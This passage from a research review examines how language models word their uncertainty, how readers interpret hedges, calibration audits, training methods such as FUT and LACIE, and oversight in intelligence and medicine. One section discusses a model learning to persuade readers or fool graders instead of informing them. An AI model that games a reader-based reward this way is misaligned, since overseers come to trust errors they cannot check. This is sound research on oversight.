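- 0.20 in the groups below 0.7.

The accuracy of each group is a weighted average over all answers:

accuracy = sum of (weight × correct) ÷ sum of weights

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ECE then follows in the usual way.

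This changes what the ECE measures. If a model uses only this phrase and is right 80% of the time, a table that puts the phrase at 0.80 gives an ECE of zero. The distribution gives about 0.10, because readers' own numbers differ from 0.80 by about that much on average. An overseer may well prefer this figure, since it includes the misjudgments of people who read the phrase unusually. The figure is harder to interpret when the model uses several phrases, because people who read "likely" as 0.9 fall into the same bin as people who read "almost certain" as 0.9, and their errors can cancel.

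Wang and colleagues first applied the method to people. They took 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, treated the more detailed CT report as the truth, and based the curves on a survey of 142 radiologists. Radiologists tended to be underconfident with weak terms such as "possibly" and overconfident with strong ones such as "likely". Calibration also varied between individual radiologists and between diseases, so a single score for radiologists would hide much of the variation, as would a single score for a language model.

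One audit of language models compared two sets of confidence phrases and their probability curves. One set came from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. For the other, GPT-4o listed the phrases and assigned their values. On science questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.20 with the survey's set and 0.11 with its own, while its accuracy hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also had much lower calibration errors with GPT-4o's set.

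This resembles the reversal in the example of models X and Y, although the two sets also contained different phrases, so the values can't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model does better with phrases and meanings that a model proposes. This is the wrong comparison for an overseer, because people will read the phrases as the undergraduates did, or in some other human way, and a low error under GPT-4o's values is little help to them. The same caution applies to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which also fits beta curves but starts from hedges and example sentences that language models write.

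### Whether words or numbers do better

Audits have produced conflicting results on whether models convey confidence better in words or in numbers. In the largest, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and used Llama 4 Maverick to judge how confidently the answers were worded. On average, words did about 10% better than stated numbers and token probabilities on both AUC and ECE.

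The models' hedges may not explain all of this advantage, for two reasons. First, small models often ignored the instructions and gave no sign of confidence, and the judge tended to score these replies as highly uncertain. Many of the replies were wrong, so this scoring raised the small models' AUC even though they had expressed no doubt. Second, the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was among the more accurate models in the audit, so it could probably tell that many of the wrong answers were wrong and may have scored them as less certain for that reason. The researchers checked the judge only in a small experiment, which they list as a limitation.

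The later study with the trained predictor does not use a knowledgeable judge, and it finds that none of the options it compares is best overall. These are AUC values on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models.

| Model | Words, ordinary prompt | Words, told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not given |
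| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not given |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The confidence GPT-5 expressed in numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its wording was close to useless for this. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. An overseer therefore can't assume that a finding about one model's wording applies to another's.

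Even these values partly reflect refusals rather than hedging, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. A refusal is a clear and useful signal, but people can understand it without interpreting words like "probably". If refusals made up half of the replies that were not correct, and the hedges in the remaining replies carried no information, the AUC would still be 0.75, because every correct answer would outrank every refusal.

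In Wang and colleagues' results, words had a larger advantage over stated probabilities when GPT-4o supplied the phrases' values, but none when the values came from the survey. On science questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.07 when it chose a phrase and 0.18 when it stated a probability. With the survey's phrases and readings, and a slightly different calculation, the error for phrases was 0.20.

The difficulty of the questions can matter more than any of these choices. In Wang and Zhang's audit, GPT-5 mini's words had an ECE of 0.05 on questions where its accuracy was 94%, 0.10 where it was 87% and 0.23 where it was 64%. The other team found an ECE of 0.48 for the same model with an ordinary prompt on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was only about 20%. A model that sounds fairly confident everywhere will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones, so ECE values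 from different question sets are little help in judging which model words its answers better.

A controlled comparison would change only the mapping from words to numbers and keep the questions, the prompt and the treatment of refusals the same. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that researchers have mostly evaluated hedging, stated confidence and refusal separately, often on few models.

### Benchmarks of stated numbers

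Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid the mapping problem by asking only for numbers. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average of

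(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% gets 0.1875 on average.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. The last column helps separate the two by showing the score each would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

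| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models tie, but Gemini's score comes more from being right and Claude's more from varying its confidence appropriately. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, gained the most from varying confidence, though one person is a weak benchmark for people in general. Five of the 15 models did worse than a guesser who always says 25%, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model, so newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated.

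In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The researchers built one of the sets, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables provide the true probability for any guess, so the researchers don't have to estimate it from counts of right and wrong answers.

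When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, while the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Their confidence rose with the true probability but by too little, as human confidence does. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the other six, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 compared with 0.15.

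These results show that some models can produce useful numbers when asked, but not that readers understand the models' words, or even that the words contain the same information as the numbers. For example, GPT-5 did well on ConfidenceBench and its stated numbers worked fairly well on SimpleQA, but its hedges on SimpleQA hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If a company cites a good score on stated numbers, that doesn't show that its chatbot communicates uncertainty well to users who never ask for a number.

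In both benchmarks, some replies expressed doubt in words. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 answers in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned a way to score them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 25% to any reply without a readable answer, including disclaimers of uncertainty. The 54 dropped answers were too few to affect the averages much, but a user would have to interpret replies like these.

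### What an audit should report

Since the choice of mapping can determine an audit's result, the audit should print the mapping in full and repeat the main analysis with at least one other plausible mapping. If model X beats model Y under one mapping and loses under another, the audit can't rank their calibration. For a judge, printing the mapping means publishing the prompt with its examples, along with the judge's scores for common phrases. For a trained predictor, it means describing which ratings the researchers discarded.

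The audit should also name the people whose readings the numbers represent. Undergraduates, radiologists and intelligence analysts may read the same phrase differently. Terranova and colleagues also found differences between languages, so a table based on English speakers may not suit a model's Italian or Japanese users. An official scale such as ICD 203 can sensibly replace readers' own numbers only if the model writes for an agency that uses that scale and the reports print the ranges.

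Audits should report the spread of readers' interpretations as well as the average. For model X's "likely" answers, the average reading among Ho and colleagues' Canadian analysts is off by only 5 points. But their readings varied so much that, if they follow a bell curve, the typical analyst is off by about 16 points. An auditor who reports only averages may work hard to choose between models X and Y because of their 3.6-point gap under ICD 203, even though most individual readers would misjudge both models by far more than that.

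Finally, the audit should report separately on answers that contain no sign of confidence. Suppose they make up 60% of a model's answers and 75% of them are correct. An auditor who treats a plain assertion as 100% confident adds 0.15 to the ECE. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, five people rated a plain assertion between 70 and 85, averaging 78. An auditor who used that average would add only about 0.02 and could describe the same model as well calibrated.

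## Attempts to make wording match what readers understand

To fix problems such as a model using "likely" too freely, researchers have tried choosing hedges from tables of how people interpret them and training models on a listener's reactions. A third option is to print a number or a key beside the text. Such remedies can aim to convey either the model's internal confidence or its accuracy. In the bridge example, a hedge that conveyed the internal confidence of 0.60 would remove the reader's misunderstanding and the model's poor choice of word but leave the 0.05 of overconfidence. A hedge that conveyed the accuracy of 0.55 would remove all three parts of the error.

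### Two early systems

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues worked with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that answered about 5% of trivia questions correctly. They trained a second network to estimate the chance that an answer was right. The system then rewrote the answer in a confident tone if the estimate was above 0.375, and in a doubtful tone otherwise. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

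The system achieved this by rarely sounding confident. Among 3,793 test answers, the number that sounded confident fell from 1,062 to 72. About 28 of those 72 were right, so most of the chatbot's roughly 190 right answers now came with a hedge. Crowdworkers judged the tone of every answer, so the study measured real readers' judgments, but they only sorted answers into categories such as "expresses uncertainty" and "confidently answers" and did not report probabilities.

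Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers, either as a percentage or as one of five words, each covering a fifth of the scale. The training target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. After training on addition and subtraction, the stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.22 on a different set of problems, better than the 0.34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the percentages did no better than a constant guess. Words and percentages performed similarly.

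No human readers took part. Meaningful words, such as "lowest" and "highest", worked slightly less well as labels than meaningless names. A model can learn to use a label consistently even if it means nothing to people, so consistent use doesn't show that readers would understand the label.

### Choosing hedges from a table of human readings

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, from October 2025, aims at internal confidence instead. Its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), trains a model on hedged versions of its own answers:

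1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A second model compares the answers. The share of the others that don't contradict an answer becomes its internal confidence.
3. A table converts this confidence into a hedge.
4. A third model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

The researchers used 5,654 questions about people, films and books, and never told the model which answers were right. They based the table on Vogel and colleagues' averages of how people read likelihood terms. The last column below gives the share of test answers in which one trained model, OLMo2 13B, used each hedge.

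| Internal confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible | 33.9% |
| 10–20% | almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 20–30% | unlikely | 3.0% |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 40–55% | possible | 7.2% |
| 55–70% | likely | 6.4% |
| 70–80% | quite likely | 3.0% |
| 80–90% | very likely | 7.5% |
| 90–100% | certain | 1.8% |

Training raised OLMo2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78 on Yona and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, where a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Asking the untrained model to hedge gave 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

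These scores measure whether a model follows its list of hedges, not whether people understand the hedges. GPT-5 judged how certain each answer sounded, and the researchers checked its judgments against 100 labels that they had assigned themselves using Vogel and colleagues' figures. They also trained a version with a different list, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and changed the examples in GPT-5's instructions to match. That version scored 0.80. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that a list of invented words might do as well.

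The human readings in the table also came from studies of isolated expressions, and readers can understand a hedge differently when it appears in an answer. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. Elsley was presumably the model's best guess, but a reader could easily take the reply as a reason to rule him out. "Perhaps Bryan Elsley, but I'm mostly guessing" would express similar doubt while still suggesting him as the answer. The model described more than half of its answers as impossible or almost impossible, so such replies are not rare.

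A newer method separates the confidence from the wording. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first train a model to attach a number to each sentence and reward it when the number is close to its internal confidence. The model also predicts how faithful its numbers are. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training gives more weight to those where this prediction is accurate, using the multiplier

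1 + [1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²]

A second language model then rewrites the response with hedges that match the numbers. Because the two stages are separate, a company could change the hedges for a new audience without repeating the expensive training. Human judges preferred the results to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average. But they judged diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability, so readers may still misread the hedges they prefer.

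### Rewriting answers with a lexicon of hedges

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, from May 2026, describes a method that edits a model's answers without changing the model. The method aims to match the confidence expressed in an answer to its accuracy, and it represents confidence as a beta distribution with parameters α and β instead of a single number. The distribution can come from the answer's wording, token probabilities or repeated answers. For example, if 18 of 20 repeated answers agree, α is 18, β is 2 and the mean is 0.90.

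The method corrects the mean with a formula fitted to questions with known answers:

log odds of new mean = w × (log odds of old mean) + b

If w = 0.5 and b = −0.7, for example, a mean of 0.90 becomes 0.60. The sum of α and β stays at 20, so the new curve has α = 12 and β = 8. The system then searches a lexicon in which every hedge has its own curve. It takes the 30 hedges with the closest means, keeps the five whose curves are most similar overall, and gives them to a language model that rewrites the answer.

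The researchers tested this on five open models and three sets of questions, fitting the correction on 30% of each set. When confidence was estimated from repeated answers, rewriting the answers lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) by 45% to 59%. When the correction was fitted on one set and tested on another, the reduction was still 30% to 62%. The wording followed the intended confidence less closely when the rewriting model chose its own hedges instead of using the lexicon.

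They also measured how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right:

surprise = (α + β) × divergence between the curve before and after learning the truth

Once the truth is known, the researchers add 1 to α if the answer was right or to β if it was wrong. A wrong answer therefore scores worse when readers agree that it sounds confident than when they disagree about how confident it sounds. The researchers call a low score "faithful", but the score measures agreement with the truth, not with the model's internal confidence.

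Language models stood in for human readers in all of these results. Three small models scored sentences containing each hedge to build the lexicon, and the same three judged the rewritten answers. If they shared an error about how people read "presumably", the lexicon would contain that error and the final test would not detect it. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Tao and colleagues' human ratings, which is encouraging, but their instructions included examples from the same set of ratings.

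### Rewarding the right reaction in a listener

Researchers who use a table or lexicon assume that readers judge confidence by the hedging words. Readers also respond to detail, tone and length, so other researchers train a model on how a listener reacts to the whole text.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, playing the listener, accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. The researchers ranked the four possible outcomes. The point values below are illustrative, because the training uses only the ranking.

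| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 2 |

An answer with probability p of being right earns an average of 2p if accepted and p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, if rejected. Sounding convincing therefore earns more on average only when p is above two thirds. Training then made the better-ranked answer to each question more probable and the worse-ranked one less so.

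The listener was instructed to ignore its own knowledge but didn't do this well, so the researchers replaced the answer with a blank. Otherwise, the listener could reject a wrong answer because it recognized the error, and the writer would learn nothing about hedging. Belem and colleagues found that models interpreting other speakers also had trouble ignoring their own knowledge. The evaluators in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* were given similar instructions but saw the full sentence, including the answer.

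Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested one trained model, Mistral 7B, on people. Five crowdworkers accepted or rejected the answers that it and the untrained version gave to the same 100 questions. The researchers excluded any question whose answer the worker already knew.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

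These judgments correspond to an AUC of 0.54 before training and 0.70 after. The simulated listener's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on a larger set of questions, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to people. But five workers are too few to show how much readers differ. Better hedging also may not explain the whole gain, because the trained model declined to answer about 25% of the questions in the larger set, compared with under 1% before training, and people can reject "I don't know" without interpreting a hedge. The human test did not include a model trained only to be correct. With the simulated listener, such a model reached an AUC of 0.58, which suggests that most of the benefit came from modeling the listener.

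### Scoring a text by the reader's forecast

Accepting or rejecting an answer is a coarse response. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a whole paragraph by the probabilities that someone assigns after reading it. The reader sees a question related to the paragraph and spreads 100% over possible answers. The model's reward is

score = log(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

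Suppose the date in the bridge model's paragraph, 1932, has a 60% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, the reader puts all the remaining probability on the true date.

| Reader's probability for 1932 | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |

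The average is highest when the reader's belief matches the true chance, 0.60. If the reader takes "likely" to mean 0.80, training should therefore teach the model to use a different phrase. Calibration in this sense depends on both the model and the reader, so the same paragraph can be well calibrated for one person and badly calibrated for another.

Band and colleagues used this to train Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic and had another model summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared in the paragraphs. They trained Llama on these summaries. In the second stage, they rewarded Llama with the score above, using a simulated reader because collecting a human forecast for every training paragraph would cost too much.

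Crowdworkers also read the paragraphs and gave probabilities, with instructions to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts were much better calibrated than those of people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be accurate, and they were no less accurate. The human results closely matched the simulated ones. This is the most direct evidence that training can change what people believe after reading a model's text.

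The study by Band and colleagues is weaker evidence about hedges, because many of the model's confidence statements are percentages that a human or simulated reader can simply copy, as in "I estimate there is a 70% likelihood that the HEXA gene is mutated". Band and colleagues acknowledge this and leave for later work whether people and models interpret ambiguous phrases the same way. There is some reason to expect that they don't, since Petridis and colleagues found that models assigned higher probabilities to most likelihood terms than people did in older surveys. Text tuned to a simulated reader that interprets the terms this way would leave people somewhat less confident than intended.

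The trained model also wrote a higher proportion of vague claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" but "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. A claim as vague as the second is unlikely to be wrong, so expressing confidence in it improves the model's measured calibration while telling the reader little.

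### Printing a number or a key

The remedy with the best evidence from human reports is to print a numerical range beside each hedge, as in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. A model trained with a short, fixed list of hedges, such as FUT's table, could do the same and write "likely (55–70%)". A reader of the bridge answer who accepted the middle of that range would expect about 63% of such answers to be right, which is 8 points too high, compared with 25 points without the range.

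Giving a number instead of a word seems to be no harder for a model. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, a version that predicted its confidence as a number scored 0.81 for faithfulness, and the version that used hedges scored 0.78. Part of that small advantage may come from skipping the step in which GPT-5 interprets the hedges.

Researchers have tested parts of this remedy with people. Band and colleagues found that crowdworkers used a model's percentages well. Villavicencio and colleagues showed people an uncertainty score with GPT-4o mini's replies, but the score did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. The tasks explain much of the difference, because the crowdworkers had to rely on the text, while Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could follow their own judgment. Warren and colleagues also tested percentages, but on replies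 that the researchers had written. These experiments all tested numbers in or beside a reply, so they don't show how much a key would help people understand a model's own hedges.

A key would also need an explanation of what its numbers measure. In FUT's table, "55–70%" is the share of repeated answers that agree. An overseer who mistook it for the chance that an answer is correct could become more confident in an answer that is merely consistent.

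### Readers far from the average

A hedge chosen for the average reader will mislead people who read it differently. How much it helps overall depends on how widely readers differ:

average squared error = (average reading − intended value)² + (standard deviation of readings)²

Choosing a better word can bring the average reading closer to the intended probability, but it doesn't reduce the spread among readers. Suppose a model uses "likely" to convey 60%. Ho and colleagues' British analysts read the word as 74% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the typical error (the root mean square difference from 60%) is 17 points. A phrase that averaged 60% with the same spread would cut the error to 10 points. For the Canadian analysts, whose readings of "likely" averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 19 points, the error would fall only from 23 points to 19.

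The average is still the best single choice when nothing is known about the reader, but a designer can also prefer phrases on which people agree. FUT's table includes "possible", one of the words they disagree about most. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* records the spread of readers' interpretations for every hedge, but oddly looks for a hedge whose spread matches that of the confidence estimate. When the estimate comes from 20 repeated answers and has a mean of 0.60, its standard deviation is about 11 points. With 100 repeated answers it would be about 5, so the system would look for a phrase that readers agree on more closely, though nothing about the readers had changed. A simpler rule would be to take the hedge with the smallest spread among those with the right average.

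Another approach is to fit the words to each reader. An overseer could assign numbers to a dozen phrases once, and the model could then choose its phrases from that table. The students in Rapoport and colleagues' study read likelihood terms quite consistently from one session to the next, so such a table might stay useful for a while. Methods that base the wording on a number, such as Liu and colleagues' two-stage system, make this easy. The approach stops working when the overseer forwards the report to a colleague, who would read words chosen for someone else, so it is better to give the number in a report with several readers.

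### Whether the model learns to persuade

A model rewarded for what its reader believes might learn to persuade readers instead of informing them. LACIE gives some grounds for this worry, because after training, the model added more details to its answers and sometimes took an authoritative tone when it was right. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that when the model is confident, it often stresses how easy the question is, which doesn't explain why the answer is correct. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted longer explanations more but were no better at judging them, so a model could gain trust by adding text.

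The main reply is that both objectives penalize misplaced confidence. LACIE ranks an accepted wrong answer below every other outcome, and under the log score, raising a reader's confidence from 0.60 to 0.95 lowers the expected reward. The human test of LACIE is consistent with this: after the model was trained, people accepted far fewer of its wrong answers and no more of its right ones, so the new tone did not make it more persuasive overall.

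But the reply depends on knowing which answers are right. Trivia questions come with an answer key, while a model's research report or security review usually doesn't. If a person does the grading, an error that convinces both the reader and the grader earns the same reward as the truth. Using a simulated reader adds another risk, because the model may learn phrases that sway the simulated reader but not people, or the reverse. To limit this, Band and colleagues penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

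A tone learned on one subject could also mislead on another, but the evidence here is mildly reassuring. On questions about common misconceptions, which LACIE's training did not include, the share of answers that an automated judge rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90% because the model declined to answer more often.

A designer can also limit the ways a model influences the reader. FUT and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* determine the answer first and then adjust the hedge, so the model has little opportunity to invent supporting details. This loses some useful information, because well-informed answers often do contain more detail. The trade still seems worthwhile for oversight, since an auditor can count how often "very likely" is right but has no comparable way to check an authoritative tone.

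## Evidence from professional oversight

An overseer who can't check everything a model writes has to choose what to check, often relying mainly on the model's wording. Misreading a hedge does harm when it changes what the overseer checks.

### What a misread word costs

Suppose a check costs 10, in money or minutes, and an error that slips through costs 50. Assume also that a check catches every error. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, skipping the check costs 50q on average, so checking is worthwhile when

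50q > 10, or q > 0.20

Suppose a well-calibrated model marks 1,000 answers "likely" when its internal confidence is 0.70, and 70% of them are right. The overseer should check all of them, but takes "likely" to mean 85%, expects only 15% of the answers to be wrong, and skips them.

| Choice | Cost for 1,000 "likely" answers |
|---|---|
| Check all | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 |
| Skip all | 300 × 50 = 15,000 |

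The misreading wastes 5,000, and the opposite mistake can waste as much. If "very likely" answers are right 90% of the time but the overseer takes the phrase to mean 75%, the overseer may spend 10,000 checking them all, when the 100 errors would have cost only 5,000.

Whether a misreading crosses the threshold matters more than its size. An overseer who reads "likely" as 79% is 9 points too high but still checks, while one who reads it as 81% skips the checks. Ho and colleagues' British analysts put "likely" at 74% on average, and an overseer with that reading would correctly check. But if the analysts' readings follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 10 points, about 27% of them would put it above 80% and skip the checks. For the Canadian analysts, the share would be about 36%.

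Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only 60% of errors, checking all 1,000 answers costs 10,000, and the 120 missed errors cost another 6,000. The total of 16,000 is more than the 15,000 cost of skipping the checks, so the overseer who misread "likely" would have made the cheaper choice by accident. At these costs, checking the "likely" answers is cheaper than skipping them only if a check catches more than two thirds of the errors.

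### Rules and arguments about AI in intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies have an official scale for words like "likely", so they could test whether a model uses those words according to the scale and whether analysts interpret them that way. Their public documents on AI in analysis contain rules, proposals and an open research question, but no such test.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, considers what a generative AI tool would have to do for its users to meet ICD 203. McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, on separating information from judgments and on considering alternatives, but not the one on expressing uncertainty. To separate information from judgments, for example, a tool that summarizes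 a surveillance report should state that a driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street before it suggests that the driver was trying to evade surveillance. McMahon chose these two standards because they seemed easier to test with a simple tool and sample data, but the paper gives criteria for a test and no results.

McMahon also cites studies of knowledge workers who let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and warns that the same habit among intelligence analysts could be catastrophic. Fluent, confident drafts and tight deadlines would both encourage it. The concern is reasonable, but only a study of analysts could show how often analysts defer to AI in this way and whether hedges would prevent it.

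The agencies' rules mostly concern responsibility and labeling. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for all the agencies, keeps staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and requires agencies to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 where it applies. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. According to Federal News Network, a separate standard from December 2024 sets out how intelligence officers should cite generative AI systems and describe a source, including whether it is credible.

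These rules can let a reader know that a passage came from a model, but they don't establish what probability the model's "likely" stands for. Copying the word into a finished report can mislead readers, because "likely" officially means 55–80% there, while the model may use it for answers that are right 40% or 90% of the time. It would be safer for the analyst to estimate the probability independently and then choose the official term for it.

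*Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from the US Air Force's Air University, asks how to verify that a model meets ICD 203's requirements for objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. A model could meet all three and still use "likely" for a 95% chance. Testing whether a model follows the likelihood scale would be fairly simple by comparison. Researchers could have a model choose terms for known probabilities, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did, and then ask analysts what probability each term conveyed.

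### OpenAI's guidance to its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does. By default, models should use conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. OpenAI suggests phrases for three situations.

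| Situation | Examples of suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The model has no leading guess | "I don't know", "I'm not sure" |
| It has a leading guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong" | "I think", "I believe", "It might be" |
| The source of the uncertainty may matter | "If my sources are correct" |

None of these phrases comes with a number. "Decent likelihood" is itself vague and could mean 20% or 60%. The second row also groups phrases that people read differently. In Wark's survey, the analysts' most common answer was 70% for "believe" and 50% for "might". A model could follow the guidance exactly and still give readers different impressions of the same internal confidence, depending on whether it wrote "I believe" or "It might be".

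OpenAI also wants models to be more explicit about uncertainty when a mistake could do more harm. This may protect users, but it makes hedges harder to interpret. A model with an internal confidence of 0.85 in both answers might state a film's release date plainly but hedge a drug dose. A reader who concludes that the model is less sure of the dose would be wrong, even if the hedge sensibly leads them to check it. Under ICD 203, by contrast, the choice of term depends only on the probability.

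The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Without weights, this ranking can't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the first four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0 and −1, and a confident wrong answer is worth −w. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average values are

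confident answer = 3p − w(1 − p)

hedged answer = 2p − (1 − p)

The confident answer is better when p > (w − 1) ÷ w. If w is 3, the model should answer without a hedge when p is above 67%, and if w is 10, when p is above 90%. Both values of w fit OpenAI's ranking, so a reader who knows the ranking still can't tell how much confidence an unhedged answer conveys.

The Model Spec's current wording may differ, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The Spec is also a goal that models may not meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and introduce tests of how well models follow it.

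An organization could have its developers require a percentage for each major claim or make the model follow an official scale, so it doesn't have to accept conversational hedges.

### Doctors reading AI answers

The most detailed experiment with professional readers tested citations instead of hedges. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

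The physicians' response to the AI depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| Case | Support | No support |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician first wrong: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician first right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasize the danger in the second row. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is a serious error, but it doesn't show that they gave the sources too much weight, because in the disagreements where a source seemed to support the AI, the AI was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Someone who couldn't tell these cases apart would have been right more often by switching.

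The AI was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where it had no apparent support, yet the physicians usually kept their own answers. Across both columns, the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of 219 cases. They would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the AI. These counts leave out disagreements in which both were wrong, and the comparison would change with a less accurate AI or if some errors did much more harm than others.

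The study also can't show how much the sources changed physicians' minds, because the physicians decided which sources were supportive. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. An experiment that randomly attached good and bad sources to the same answer would separate the two effects.

Clinicians' edits offer more direct evidence about hedges. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions that clinicians at University of California Health signed. The AI systems wrote the drafts from recorded conversations with patients. Among 62,811 note sections, 6,568 had edits that changed hedges or other certainty terms within a rewritten sentence. Of these, 52% moved toward uncertainty and 38% toward certainty. The most common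 swap, made 71 times, was from "likely" to "possibly".

There is only weak evidence that the clinicians found the AI's wording too confident. The rewritten passages contained 49% more hedges than the originals, but they were also 43% longer, so the number of hedges per hundred words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The list of hedges also included "or" and "if", so some of the edits may have had little to do with confidence.

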